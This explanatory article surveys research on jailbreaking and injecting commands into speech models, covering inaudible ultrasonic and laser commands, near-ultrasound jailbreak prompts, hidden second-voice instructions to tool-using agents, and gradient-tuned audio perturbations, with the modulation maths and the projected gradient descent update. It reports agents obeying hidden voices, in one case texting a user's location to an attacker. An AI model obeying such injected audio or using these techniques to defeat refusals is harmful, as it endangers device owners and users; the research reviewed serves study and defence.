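# Jailbreak attacks through the audio channel of speech models

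## How speech models take in sound and how they are jailbroken

A speech model is a language model that accepts spoken input, whether or not it also answers aloud. ChatGPT's voice mode runs on one, and businesses use others to take restaurant bookings and handle customer support by phone. Developers train these models, like text chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The first jailbreaks were written as text. An audio jailbreak is delivered as sound, so its author can manipulate the words, the delivery (the speaker's pitch, speed, emotion, accent and loudness) or the recording itself.

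More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much risk the audio channel adds beyond that of text, and much of the disagreement stems from how systems process sound before it reaches the language model.

### From microphone to answer

Suppose someone takes 3.2 seconds to ask a phone, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The phone measures the air pressure at its microphone 16,000 times a second, a common rate for speech. Each measurement is called a sample, and the full list of samples is the waveform. The waveform of this question is a list of 51,200 numbers.

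A cascaded system hands that list to a speech recogniser, which writes out the eleven words. Only the text goes on to the language model, and a third program reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT voice mode worked this way. The language model receives nothing else from the recording, such as the accent, the hurry or the kettle in the background. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) lists tone and pacing among the cues that such systems ignored. An attacker can therefore use the sound itself to influence the language model only by changing the transcript. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, treat the cascade as a limiting case in which the audio becomes text before any reasoning happens, so a jailbreak that works when typed also works when spoken if the recogniser gets the words right.

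In an end-to-end model, the language model receives a representation of the sound itself, not only a transcript. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives settings that can be used to trace the egg question through such a model. Software first slides a 25-millisecond window (400 samples) along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, measuring the energy in each of 128 frequency bands at every step. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is. Systems of this kind usually take the logarithm of each value so that quiet sounds are not lost beside loud ones. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of about 320 columns by 128 rows that shows which pitches were present at each moment.

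A neural network called the audio encoder then turns the grid into a shorter sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent what the person said and some of how it sounded. Qwen's developers trained its encoder on 40 million hours of audio paired with text. It produces one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of sound, so the egg question becomes 20 vectors.

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of a fixed length. The audio vectors have to match this format, so a projector converts them. The projector can be very simple. The continuous-feature design in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) joins neighbouring frames and passes them through a single linear layer. The converted audio vectors are then combined with the vectors of any typed text in one sequence, and the language model predicts its answer from the whole sequence,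 token by token.

Some developers use discrete audio tokens instead of continuous features. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that takes in audio at 24,000 samples a second and replaces every 600 samples with one entry from a codebook of 4,096, which gives 40 tokens a second, or 128 for the egg question. The developers added the codes to the model's text vocabulary, so sound enters as a flat sequence like text and the training software needs no changes. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both designs, giving its language model continuous features and a separate stream of 25 audio tokens a second. In all these designs, a user can alter any of the tens of thousands of numbers in a short recording, whereas the typed question has only eleven words to alter.

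However, an end-to-end design doesn't guarantee that the sound of the speech affects the answer. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models with cascades built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio (a 2024 model) behaved quite differently from its own. The models retained information about the manner of speaking but made little use of it. An attack that depends on delivery could plausibly work on one end-to-end model and have no effect on another.

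Current products also mix the two designs. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. A single audio model handles the conversation and delegates harder questions to a different model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a developer version in September, in which the second model can be a text model such as GPT‑6 Astra. In that setup, a hard spoken request goes first to an end-to-end model and then to a text model, each with its own safety training.

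### How models learn to refuse

Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In a supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a safety-related prompt along with the written policy for that kind of request, then produces a chain of reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

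In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates answers, other models grade them, and training pushes it towards answers that score well. OpenAI used to base the reward on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT‑5 it switched to a product, *r = h × s*, where *h* grades helpfulness and *s* grades safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. A refusal that offers a decent alternative might have *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.5. Models trained this way often give general guidance where an older model would have refused outright, so testers can no longer work out how many answers were harmful by counting refusals.

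Little of the safety training in open speech models seems to involve sound. Developers take a text model that already refuses harmful requests and attach an audio encoder to it. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested three such models on spoken versions of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the requests, so the refusals carry over to speech. Roh and colleagues still consider these refusals fragile, because the models inherited them from text training and nobody reinforced them with audio safety data.

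Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the inherited part directly. In the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Omni, they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They deleted it at one place at a time and measured how strongly the model's first output token still leaned towards a refusal. Deleting it at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered the score by 7.10, enough to remove that leaning. Deleting the matching direction at the projector lowered it by 0.013. A direction they computed from typed prompts alone had 99% of the effect on spoken ones. This is good evidence that, for plainly read requests, refusal depends on the text model at the core. The evidence is weaker for shouted or accented speech, since one synthetic voice read every prompt word for word. A lower score also doesn't always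 change the full answer. In one of the five models they studied, the deletion shifted the score about as much but never turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

Closed models showed a similar carry-over early on. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model's output was "not unsafe" in 95% of text safety tests and 93% of the same tests converted to speech. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise and echoes weakened the model's safety behaviour. By 2026 OpenAI no longer relied on transfer alone. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes new tests built from real users' recordings and generated speech, and rounds of red teaming (attacks by testers the company recruits) that included audio-specific perturbations.

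### Where the safeguards sit

A product can stop a harmful exchange before the request reaches the model, within the model, or by checking the model's output. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran a moderation classifier over transcripts of both the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the output if either contained harmful language. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor live sessions and can halt them, along with guardrails that outside developers can add. GPT‑Live's safeguards check inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call.

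Parts of this system still run on text. Uberti and Malkani explain that some of OpenAI's safety infrastructure expects separate turns, so a server assembles them from partial transcripts and timing signals. A filter that works on transcripts can catch harmful words in any voice, but it can't use tone or pace. Anyone who downloads an open model gets its trained refusals but no filters unless they add them. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest comparisons of attacks on ten open models, and they warn that commercial voice products, with their extra layers, may behave quite differently.

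### Jailbreaks and audio injection

Jailbreaking through sound differs from audio injection, in which a third party places instructions in sound so that a model obeys them instead of its user. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by who the attacker is and what they control. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who chooses the speech, any typed text and any attached recording. The audio doesn't need to sound natural, because there is nobody to hide the attack from.

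A user might ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting in which one participant has doctored their own audio so that the summary recommends a particular café. The participant controls only part of the recording and doesn't know how the user will phrase the request, so the attack has to work for many phrasings. It also has to escape notice, because the user may be listening. The output need not break any safety policy, since recommending a café or sending an email is harmless. The problem is that the instruction came from someone other than the user. This is an injection, in which the model fails to keep the user's instructions separate from the material the user wants processed, rather than a jailbreak, in which the model fails to refuse a request it should refuse.

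The same techniques can serve both. The most important is the perturbation, a change to the waveform that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. The change is often too small for a listener to notice.

### How researchers describe and score attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate how each small change in the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and read the replies, as is usual with a closed commercial model. They may therefore prepare the attack on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and hope it also works on the target. Chen and colleagues assume white-box access in their injection work, arguing that many companies publish their speech models or closely related ones. *The Alignment Curse* includes tests under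 a stricter limit on input, where the attacker can use audio but no typed text.

Most experiments feed the model an audio file. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone picks it up. This adds echo and noise, which can stop a precisely computed perturbation from working.

The main measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The judge is the person or model that decides which answers are harmful. Roh and colleagues used a classifier built for this purpose, while Feng and colleagues used a language model and compared its labels with those of human annotators.

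The query budget, the number of tries an attacker is allowed per request, can greatly change the measured success rate. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the expected success rate is 5% with one try per request. With 20 tries, where any single success counts, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the model is no weaker. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but in practice some requests get through quickly and others never do. The choice of test requests also matters. Before any further training, Kimi-Audio, one of the models that Roh and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the spoken requests in AdvBench and 14.2% of those in another set, SafetyBench, as scored by the same judge.

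Two other numbers help in interpreting an attack's success rate. The first is how often a model gives harmful answers without any attack. Feng and colleagues got harmful answers to 7.1% of requests, averaged over their ten models, just by having a synthetic voice read the requests aloud. The second is the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model or its safeguards refuse. It matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. This rate averaged 17.1% in the same models with no defence added.

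### What is in dispute

Five explanations are on offer for what audio adds to the risk:

- Any sound within a microphone's reach can act as a command, including sounds that people nearby do not recognise as speech.
- A waveform is a continuous signal, so an attacker can tune it against a model in small steps that typed words do not allow.
- Safety training covers what people ask far better than how they sound, so a change of delivery can get a refused request answered.
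- The words do most of the work, as they do in text, and a spoken role-play succeeds for the same reasons as a typed one.
- Deployed products are safer than the research papers suggest, because the papers mostly attack open models under favourable conditions.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether a read-aloud prompt, a text jailbreak converted to audio by a text-to-speech system, works better or worse than the typed original. The second is whether sounds tuned on open models still work on closed ones and over the air. The third is what goes wrong inside a model when an attack succeeds. The model may fail to detect the harmful meaning, or it may detect it but not refuse. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, found signs of the latter, as risk was still readable in the middle layers of jailbroken models while their tendency to refuse stayed near zero. The fourth is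 whether any defence can stop audio attacks without also refusing ordinary speech.

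## The view that any sound in earshot can be a command

The oldest of the five explanations comes from researchers who attacked Siri, Google Now and Alexa years before those assistants used large language models. They located the weakness in the voice channel itself. An attacker has to reach a keyboard to type on it, but *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes voice as "a broadcast channel open to any attacker" who can make a sound near the device. The assistants of the time mostly acted on what they picked up, no matter who had said it.

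Television broadcasts have triggered voice assistants without any hacking. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023) recount two cases in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*. In 2017, a Burger King advert asked Google's assistant about the Whopper, and devices in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia article. Somebody then edited the article to list cyanide as an ingredient. In the other case, a news presenter's joke caused Amazon Echo speakers to try to order a $160 dollhouse.

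Viewers could at least hear what was happening and step in. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that they had little other protection. Siri and Google Now treated an owner and a stranger alike, so an owner's best chance of catching an unauthorised command was to overhear it. Much of the later research looked for ways to keep owners from noticing such commands.

### Commands that sound like noise

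The speech recognisers of the time discarded everything in a recording except a summary, similar to a log-mel spectrogram, of the energy at different pitches in each short slice. Vaidya and colleagues computed a deliberately coarse version of this summary for a spoken command, then rebuilt a waveform from it. The result kept enough of what the recogniser used and lost much of what people rely on to follow speech. (The paper's title comes from a related quirk. Google Now often took the words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google".)

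The researchers played five commands to a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone from speakers 30 centimetres away, and every distorted recording they had selected worked. They also paid online workers to transcribe the recordings. More than 95% of the workers transcribed the undistorted "OK Google" perfectly, while the typical transcription of the distorted version missed it completely. The gap was smaller for the other commands, which were longer and gave more contextual clues. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidate recordings, and the team preferred the ones that people found hardest to understand. A real attacker could do the same sifting in private, so this selection is less of a flaw than it would be in most experiments.

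Carlini and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the 2015 paper, repeated the attack in a conference room with background noise. The speakers stood about three metres from two phones running Google's recogniser, which detected no speech beyond 3.5 metres. The phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of the normal ones, while people understood 41% and 81% respectively.

Results varied widely between commands. Phones recognized the distorted version of "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people understood it 22% of the time, which is close to what an attacker would want. The attack backfired for "call 911", with people understanding 94% of the distorted recordings and phones recognizing only 40%. The researchers had thought this recording was unintelligible, but they were poor judges of how it sounded to others because they already knew what it said.

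Carlini and colleagues concealed commands much better when they had white-box access, but their target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, rather than a commercial assistant. Because they knew how Sphinx matched sounds to words, they could search directly for a waveform that it would transcribe as the intended command. They also made each speech sound far shorter than a human speaker would, which had little effect on Sphinx but made the command much harder for listeners to understand. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 plays. Only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning, and in a separate test most listeners didn't try to transcribe the sound, apparently because they didn't take it for speech. Carlini and colleagues described such audio as "noise to humans, but speech to devices" in a talk on the work.

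The attack was impractical. The first versions worked as audio files but failed when played through a loudspeaker, so the researchers had to play and re-record the sound repeatedly while computing it. One command took 32 hours to make. They tested it half a metre from the microphone, in a room with almost no background noise, through the same loudspeaker they had used to make it. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) later identified this as the general problem with hidden commands, which often depended on knowledge of one model's internals and on particular microphones and speakers. They tried to remove both dependencies.

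### Why a microphone picks up ultrasound

A distorted command is still audible, and an owner may wonder what the noise was. Two papers from 2017, *DolphinAttack* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues and *Inaudible Voice Commands* by Song and Mittal, showed that attackers can also use commands people cannot hear. Both teams sent commands at frequencies above 20 kilohertz (kHz), roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and ordinary microphones turned them back into speech. Vaidya and colleagues had assumed that this could not work because recognisers filter out sound beyond the range of speech.

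This works because microphones are slightly imperfect. Ideally, the voltage a microphone puts out would be proportional to the sound pressure coming in. Real microphones and their amplifiers add a small squared term:

*s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²*

Squaring a signal creates frequencies that it didn't contain. Song and Mittal give the example of two inaudible tones at 25 and 30 kHz. Squaring their sum produces, among other frequencies, an audible tone at 5 kHz, the difference between them.

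The same thing can be done with speech. Let *m(t)* be the waveform of a spoken command and let *f* be the frequency of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier. The attacker makes the loudness of the carrier rise and fall with the speech, as an AM radio station does with a radio wave:

*s_in = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft)*

All the energy of this signal lies close to *f*, so people in the room hear nothing. Now put it through the squared term. Since cos²*x* = ½(1 + cos 2*x*), the result is:

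*B·s_in² = (B/2)·(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)·(1 + cos(4πft))*

The part multiplied by cos(4π*ft*) sits around twice the carrier frequency. The linear part, *A·s_in*, sits around the carrier itself. The microphone circuit has a low-pass filter that removes both of these, and what remains is:

*B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)²*

The first term is a constant and makes no sound. The second is the original command, scaled by *B*. The third is distortion, which stays small as long as *m* does. If *m* never exceeds 0.2, for instance, the distortion peaks at a tenth of the speech level.

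The filter is meant to keep ultrasound out of the recording, but it doesn't help because the squaring happens earlier, in the membrane and the amplifier. By the time the signal reaches the filter, the copy of the command is at ordinary speech frequencies, so the filter lets it through. The derivation doesn't depend on what comes after the microphone, so a cascaded system would transcribe the copy and an end-to-end model would encode it.

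Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. They got an iPhone to start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. The maximum distance was 175 centimetres for an iPhone 4s, 165 for an Amazon Echo, 10 for the Audi and 2 for an iPhone 6 Plus, which woke up but didn't carry out the command that followed. Song and Mittal repeated one command 50 times per device to measure reliability. An Android phone three metres away responded to all 50, and an Echo two metres away responded to 40. They also found that range grew with the loudspeaker's power, from 2.2 to 3.5 metres for the phone.

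At least one assistant did check who was speaking. By 2017, Siri was supposed to respond to "Hey Siri" only in its owner's voice. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and then played the phrase in 89 others, of which 35 woke it. Once awake, Siri didn't check the speaker, and a command to place a call worked in all 89 voices. A stranger with a few dozen synthetic voices therefore had a good chance of passing the check, and had to pass it only once.

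### Lasers, tabletops and a speaker that commands itself

An attacker can't extend the range of an ultrasonic attack just by turning up the volume. The loudspeaker has the same imperfection as the microphone, so at high power it starts to emit an audible copy of the command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to avoid this by splitting the signal across 61 speakers. That attack reached about 7.6 metres in the open and less through a window.

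Their own attack used laser light, which the microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to as if it were sound. An attacker aims a laser at the microphone's opening and varies the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. They used this to control devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test, and also between buildings and through closed windows. A beam with the power of a laser pointer was enough for many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about twelve times as much. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the device, but can also watch its indicator lights to see whether a command has worked.

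Sugawara and colleagues argue that manufacturers had assumed anyone close enough to speak to a device had permission to use it, since walls and locked doors would keep everyone else away. That assumption failed once an attacker could send a command through a window. In their 2016 talk, Carlini and colleagues had suggested that a hidden command could someday be used to send money. Four years later, Sugawara and colleagues could use injected commands to shop at the owner's expense, unlock a front door, open a garage, and start a car linked to the owner's account. Some of these actions required a PIN, but some systems let attackers keep guessing until they found the right one.

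Other researchers worked on the equipment problem. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, name two of the later ultrasonic attacks. SurfingAttack sends the signal through a solid surface such as a tabletop, but still needed specialised hardware. NUIT used near-ultrasound, at the very top of the range of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can reproduce, so the attack can come from a device already in the room. According to Ling and colleagues, attacks of this kind could deliver short commands but distorted long ones too much to be reliable.

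*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an attacker needs no second device to play the commands, because an Amazon Echo would act on commands from its own loudspeaker. The attacker can play audio on the Echo through a malicious radio app, which the owner has to open, or through a phone that the attacker has paired with the Echo while nearby. The Echo normally lowers its volume after detecting its wake word, which cuts off the rest of the command, but a further flaw could prevent this and roughly doubled the recognition rate. With the flaws combined, the Echo carried out 99% of the commands correctly. In trials in three volunteers' homes, the attack went unnoticed and kept working in most cases. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity.

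Esposito and colleagues also tried hidden commands made with the best tools they could find, but these succeeded too rarely to be worth using. They settled on plain synthetic speech that anyone in the room would have understood. This supports the broad form of the view, that the problem is that the device accepts commands from anyone. It also counts against the idea that disguised sound was the most practical threat, since clear speech in an empty room worked better.

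### Were these attacks jailbreaks?

One objection is that these attacks were not jailbreaks. Google Now had no safety training and would turn on airplane mode for anyone who asked. The attackers gave commands that the device would have accepted from its owner, so they had no refusal to overcome. Today these attacks would be called audio injections. Because these assistants converted speech to text before acting on it, the attacks were roughly equivalent to letting a stranger type on the device. They don't show whether a language model that refuses a typed request would grant the same request when spoken.

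The objection holds for the early papers, but it doesn't settle whether the open channel matters for language models. Two papers from 2026 tested that directly.

Ling and colleagues used near-ultrasound to send jailbreak prompts to language models. A jailbreak prompt is much longer than a command like "turn on airplane mode", and a few garbled words can ruin it. The researchers therefore measured how the path between an ordinary loudspeaker and microphone distorts a signal, and applied roughly the opposite distortion in advance to cancel it. They prepared short, easily pronounced prompts on open surrogate models and limited themselves to one try per request.

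The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with an iPhone one metre from the loudspeaker. A judge model scored each answer between 0 and 1 on how far the tested model complied, and again on how specific and convincing the harmful content was. These scores aren't success rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages in other papers. The results below are for prompts prepared on the same surrogate, Llama 3.1. The last column is for AutoDAN, an older method of writing text jailbreaks, whose prompts the researchers sent over the same inaudible channel.

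| Target | Input to the model | Compliance | Specific and convincing | Compliance with AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | transcript | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Grok-4 | transcript | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | transcript | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4-Voice | sound | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | sound | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With Grok-4 as the target, compliance fell only from 0.78 at one metre to 0.76 at four metres, a distance well beyond the range of *DolphinAttack*. Street noise and restaurant chatter also had little effect. When 32 listeners tried to tell background noise with a hidden prompt from the same noise without one, they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the setting, which is no better than guessing. The listeners were all adults, however, and the signal in *Sirens' Whisper* extends to frequencies just below 20 kHz, which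 Zhang and colleagues had avoided because children can hear them.

A jailbreak can reach both end-to-end and cascaded language models through a sound that adults nearby don't notice, but its success depended mostly on the wording of the prompt. When Ling and colleagues removed the template of written instructions from their prompts, Grok-4's compliance score dropped from 0.78 to 0.18. Jailbreaks written by other methods also worked over this channel if a voice could read them intelligibly. With a different surrogate, AutoDAN did slightly better than the team's own prompts against DeepSeek. Methods that append strings of near-random text mostly failed because the transcripts were badly wrong.

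The tests also don't cover the companies' own voice apps, which have their own microphone processing and may have further filters. The researchers built a cascade instead. They recorded the sound, ran it through a commercial transcription service they chose and passed the text to Grok-4, DeepSeek and GLM-4-Air, which never received the sound itself.

It is unclear who would want an inaudible jailbreak for an assistant that only answers questions. Users attacking their own assistant have nobody to hide the sound from. If a stranger attacks someone else's phone, the forbidden answer goes to the phone's owner, who didn't ask for it. The attack is much more useful when the assistant can take actions, but then the stranger may not need to request anything a model would refuse.

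### Instructions spoken over the user

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 assistants of that kind, multimodal agents that accept audio and can operate tools such as maps, messaging and payments. While a user made an ordinary request, a second voice gave the agent a different instruction. The researchers disguised the second voice in ten ways, including ultrasound, whispering, unusual speed, and a language the user might not understand. They ran the agents in a sandbox with simulated tools and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the second voice.

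The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable at 69%, followed by the audio version of GPT-4o (a 2024 model) at 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least vulnerable at 27%. Success varied more by disguise than by model. Ultrasound worked 82% of the time, foreign languages 72%, and whispered instructions 6%. The attacks also reduced the share of users' requests that agents completed, from 76% when nobody else was speaking to 25%.

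Flash-Lite's low figure is probably weak evidence of security, because it completed only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with better hearing are more exposed, since they can pick out an instruction from mixed audio that a weaker model couldn't. If so, the problem could get worse as speech models improve. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash doesn't fit this pattern. It completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but followed the second voice only 45% of the time. Its high completion rate shows that this difference isn't due to a general inability to follow spoken instructions.

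Ultrasonic attacks depend on a real microphone, so the physical tests are better evidence about them than the main benchmark, which was a digital simulation. At half a metre, the methods succeeded 69% of the time on average with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device and 28% with it at a right angle. The researchers also had 20 volunteers ask a Doubao AI phone for the weather and a travel route while hidden instructions played. The inaudible instructions succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. In one demonstration, the phone shared its live location and texted the link to the attacker. The equipment for the volunteer study included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker, so it was less portable than the ordinary loudspeakers in *Sirens' Whisper*. Liu and colleagues caution that a tool call in a sandbox doesn't prove that a deployed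 product would carry out the same action.

None of this involved getting past a refusal, since a phone assistant should share a location when its owner asks. Like the Echo that tried to order a dollhouse, the agents failed by treating a voice in the room as the user's. The remedies that follow from this view, such as better microphone filters and checks on who is speaking, therefore act on the channel and don't change the model's refusals.

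The hidden signals in both 2026 papers carry spoken instructions, and the model responds to their meaning. An attacker with access to a model's weights can instead compute a perturbation that steers the model directly, as the injection attack AudioHijack does.

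## The view that a continuous signal can be tuned against the model

A second explanation locates the danger in the signal itself, and perturbations like AudioHijack's are the main evidence for it. An attacker can raise or lower each sample of a waveform by any amount, but can change a typed request only by swapping words. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) argue in *SpeechGuard* that this makes systems that take in sound or images easier to attack than text-only systems. If they are right, a model that refuses every harmful request it hears in an ordinary voice could still be easy to jailbreak by altering the audio.

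### Why many tiny changes add up

Five seconds of speech contains 80,000 samples, while a sentence of that length has about 20 tokens. Text still offers an enormous number of possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20. Audio and text differ in how easily an attacker can search the possible inputs.

The attacker first needs to measure how far the model is from giving the response they want. This measure, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that response, so a lower loss means the response is more likely. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how fast the loss changes with the value of each audio sample. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for all 80,000 samples.

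Let *x* be the waveform, *δ* the perturbation and *g* the gradient. For small changes:

*L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ*

Suppose the attacker may change each sample by at most *e*. The best they can do is lower every sample whose gradient is positive by *e*, and raise every sample whose gradient is negative by *e*. Every term then reduces the loss, and the total reduction is:

*e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)*

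If *e* is 0.001 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and every gradient has a size of 0.05 (an invented figure), changing one sample lowers the loss by only 0.00005. Changing all 80,000 lowers it by 4, which makes the wanted response about 55 times as likely. Random noise of the same size would raise the loss at some samples and lower it at others, for a typical net change of about 0.014, roughly 1/280 of the change from the tuned perturbation.

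Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation for image classifiers and expected the effect to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to the square root of that number, because networks with more inputs usually start out with smaller weights on each one. A network with four times as many inputs would therefore be about twice as vulnerable. Their proof covers feedforward networks before training. Trained image classifiers showed the same pattern in their experiments, though stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network's responses smooth) weakened it. The square-root rule applies to speech models only by analogy.

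Attackers can compute gradients for text too, because a language model turns each token into a vector. But a small step from one token's vector usually leads to a vector that matches no token, so it can't be typed. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes how the best-known white-box text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), handles this. GCG uses the gradient to choose which tokens to replace, but every update has to end on a real token. A 20-token prompt has about two million possible single-token swaps. The method works, but it needs a lot of computing and produces unnatural-looking text.

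### Following the gradient in small steps

The approximation above holds only for small changes. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found this when they attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. One large step in the direction of the gradient lowered the loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off while the transcription was still far from the phrase they wanted. They attributed this to the depth of the network and to the preprocessing, which resembles the log-mel step. The first-order argument therefore doesn't guarantee that a whole attack will succeed, though it explains why each small step helps.

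Attackers get around this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The standard method is projected gradient descent:

*xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )*

Here *xₖ* is the waveform after *k* steps and *α* is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each sample should move. The projection, Π, keeps each sample within *e* of its value in the original recording. The attacker repeats the update until the model gives the wanted response.

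That response can be very short. Peri and colleagues aimed for an agreement followed by a restatement of the question. For a harmless request, this would be "Sure, here is how to boil an egg." An attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the answer, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

### From wrong transcripts to harmful answers

The first attacks of this kind targeted speech recognisers, whose preprocessing was the first obstacle. Earlier hidden voice commands were new, noise-like waveforms. Carlini and Wagner instead computed gradients through the preprocessing and the network together, which let them make slight changes to an existing recording. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and got DeepSpeech to transcribe every phrase exactly. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the original, or about 1/35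 of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or miss speech altogether. Each perturbation took about an hour to compute, and none worked after playback through a loudspeaker.

People could still hear many of these changes. Carlini and Wagner called theirs nearly inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that listeners could easily identify the perturbations of the time. A limit on how much each audio sample can change is a poor guide to what people notice. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hearing the Unspoken* that the ear responds to energy and that louder sounds can mask a change completely.

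Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, hid perturbations using masking, the effect by which a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches harder to hear. They chose where to hide a perturbation using the same hearing thresholds that MP3 compression uses to discard sounds listeners wouldn't notice. Against Kaldi, a widely used open recogniser, they succeeded in up to 98% of cases, with under two minutes of computing for ten seconds of audio. None of their listeners could make out the hidden phrases. Qin and colleagues also used masking and reached 100% success with full sentences as targets.

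Peri and colleagues left out masking because their perturbations were already extremely quiet. They built four speech models by joining an audio encoder to one of two open language models, Flan-T5 or Mistral, and trained them on spoken safety examples. Before the attack, the models responded safely to between 81% and 98% of the harmful questions, which were recorded by 15 people. The attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the questions that had received safe responses, using perturbations that averaged less than a millionth of the speech's energy. Safety training on audio therefore didn't protect these models from the attack, at least at this small scale.

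Random noise succeeded on 0.3% to 7.3% of the same questions, but the comparison favoured the attack. An attack had up to 100 steps and succeeded as soon as the judge marked an answer as harmful, whereas noise got three tries at each volume. This hardly matters for the model least affected by noise. Its success rate was at most 0.6% over three tries, which would grow to about 18% over 100 if the tries were independent. The same calculation gives 92% for the most affected model, so the comparison is much weaker evidence that tuning was necessary there.

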